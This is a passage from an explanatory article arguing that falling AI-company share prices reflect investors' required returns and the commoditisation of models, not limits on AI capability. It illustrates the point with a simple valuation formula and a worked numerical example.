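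None of these concerns is about what AI can do. A share's price depends on the profits investors expect and the return they demand for waiting. A simple model is:

price = next year's profit / (required return − growth in profit)

Suppose a company will earn $4 a share next year, its profits grow by 5 percent a year, and investors want a return of 9 percent. The share is worth $100. If investors start to demand 10 percent because borrowing has become riskier, the share is worth $80, a fifth less, even though the company's AI works as well as before.

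Better AI can lower share prices. If models become commodities, as Krishna predicts, each improvement may soon spread to every supplier and benefit customers more than shareholders. A cheaper way to run AI could also reduce demand for chips, at least for a while.

The timing does not suggest that investors had discovered a limit to AI's abilities either. Anthropic reported its 41.3 percent result on the Remote Labor Index on 9 November, four days after the Nasdaq's worst day of the autumn. A fall in share prices would be stronger evidence about AI's abilities if it followed signs that new models had stopped improving, or that large customers were cancelling contracts because agents could not do the work. Even then, those signs would be better evidence than the share prices.
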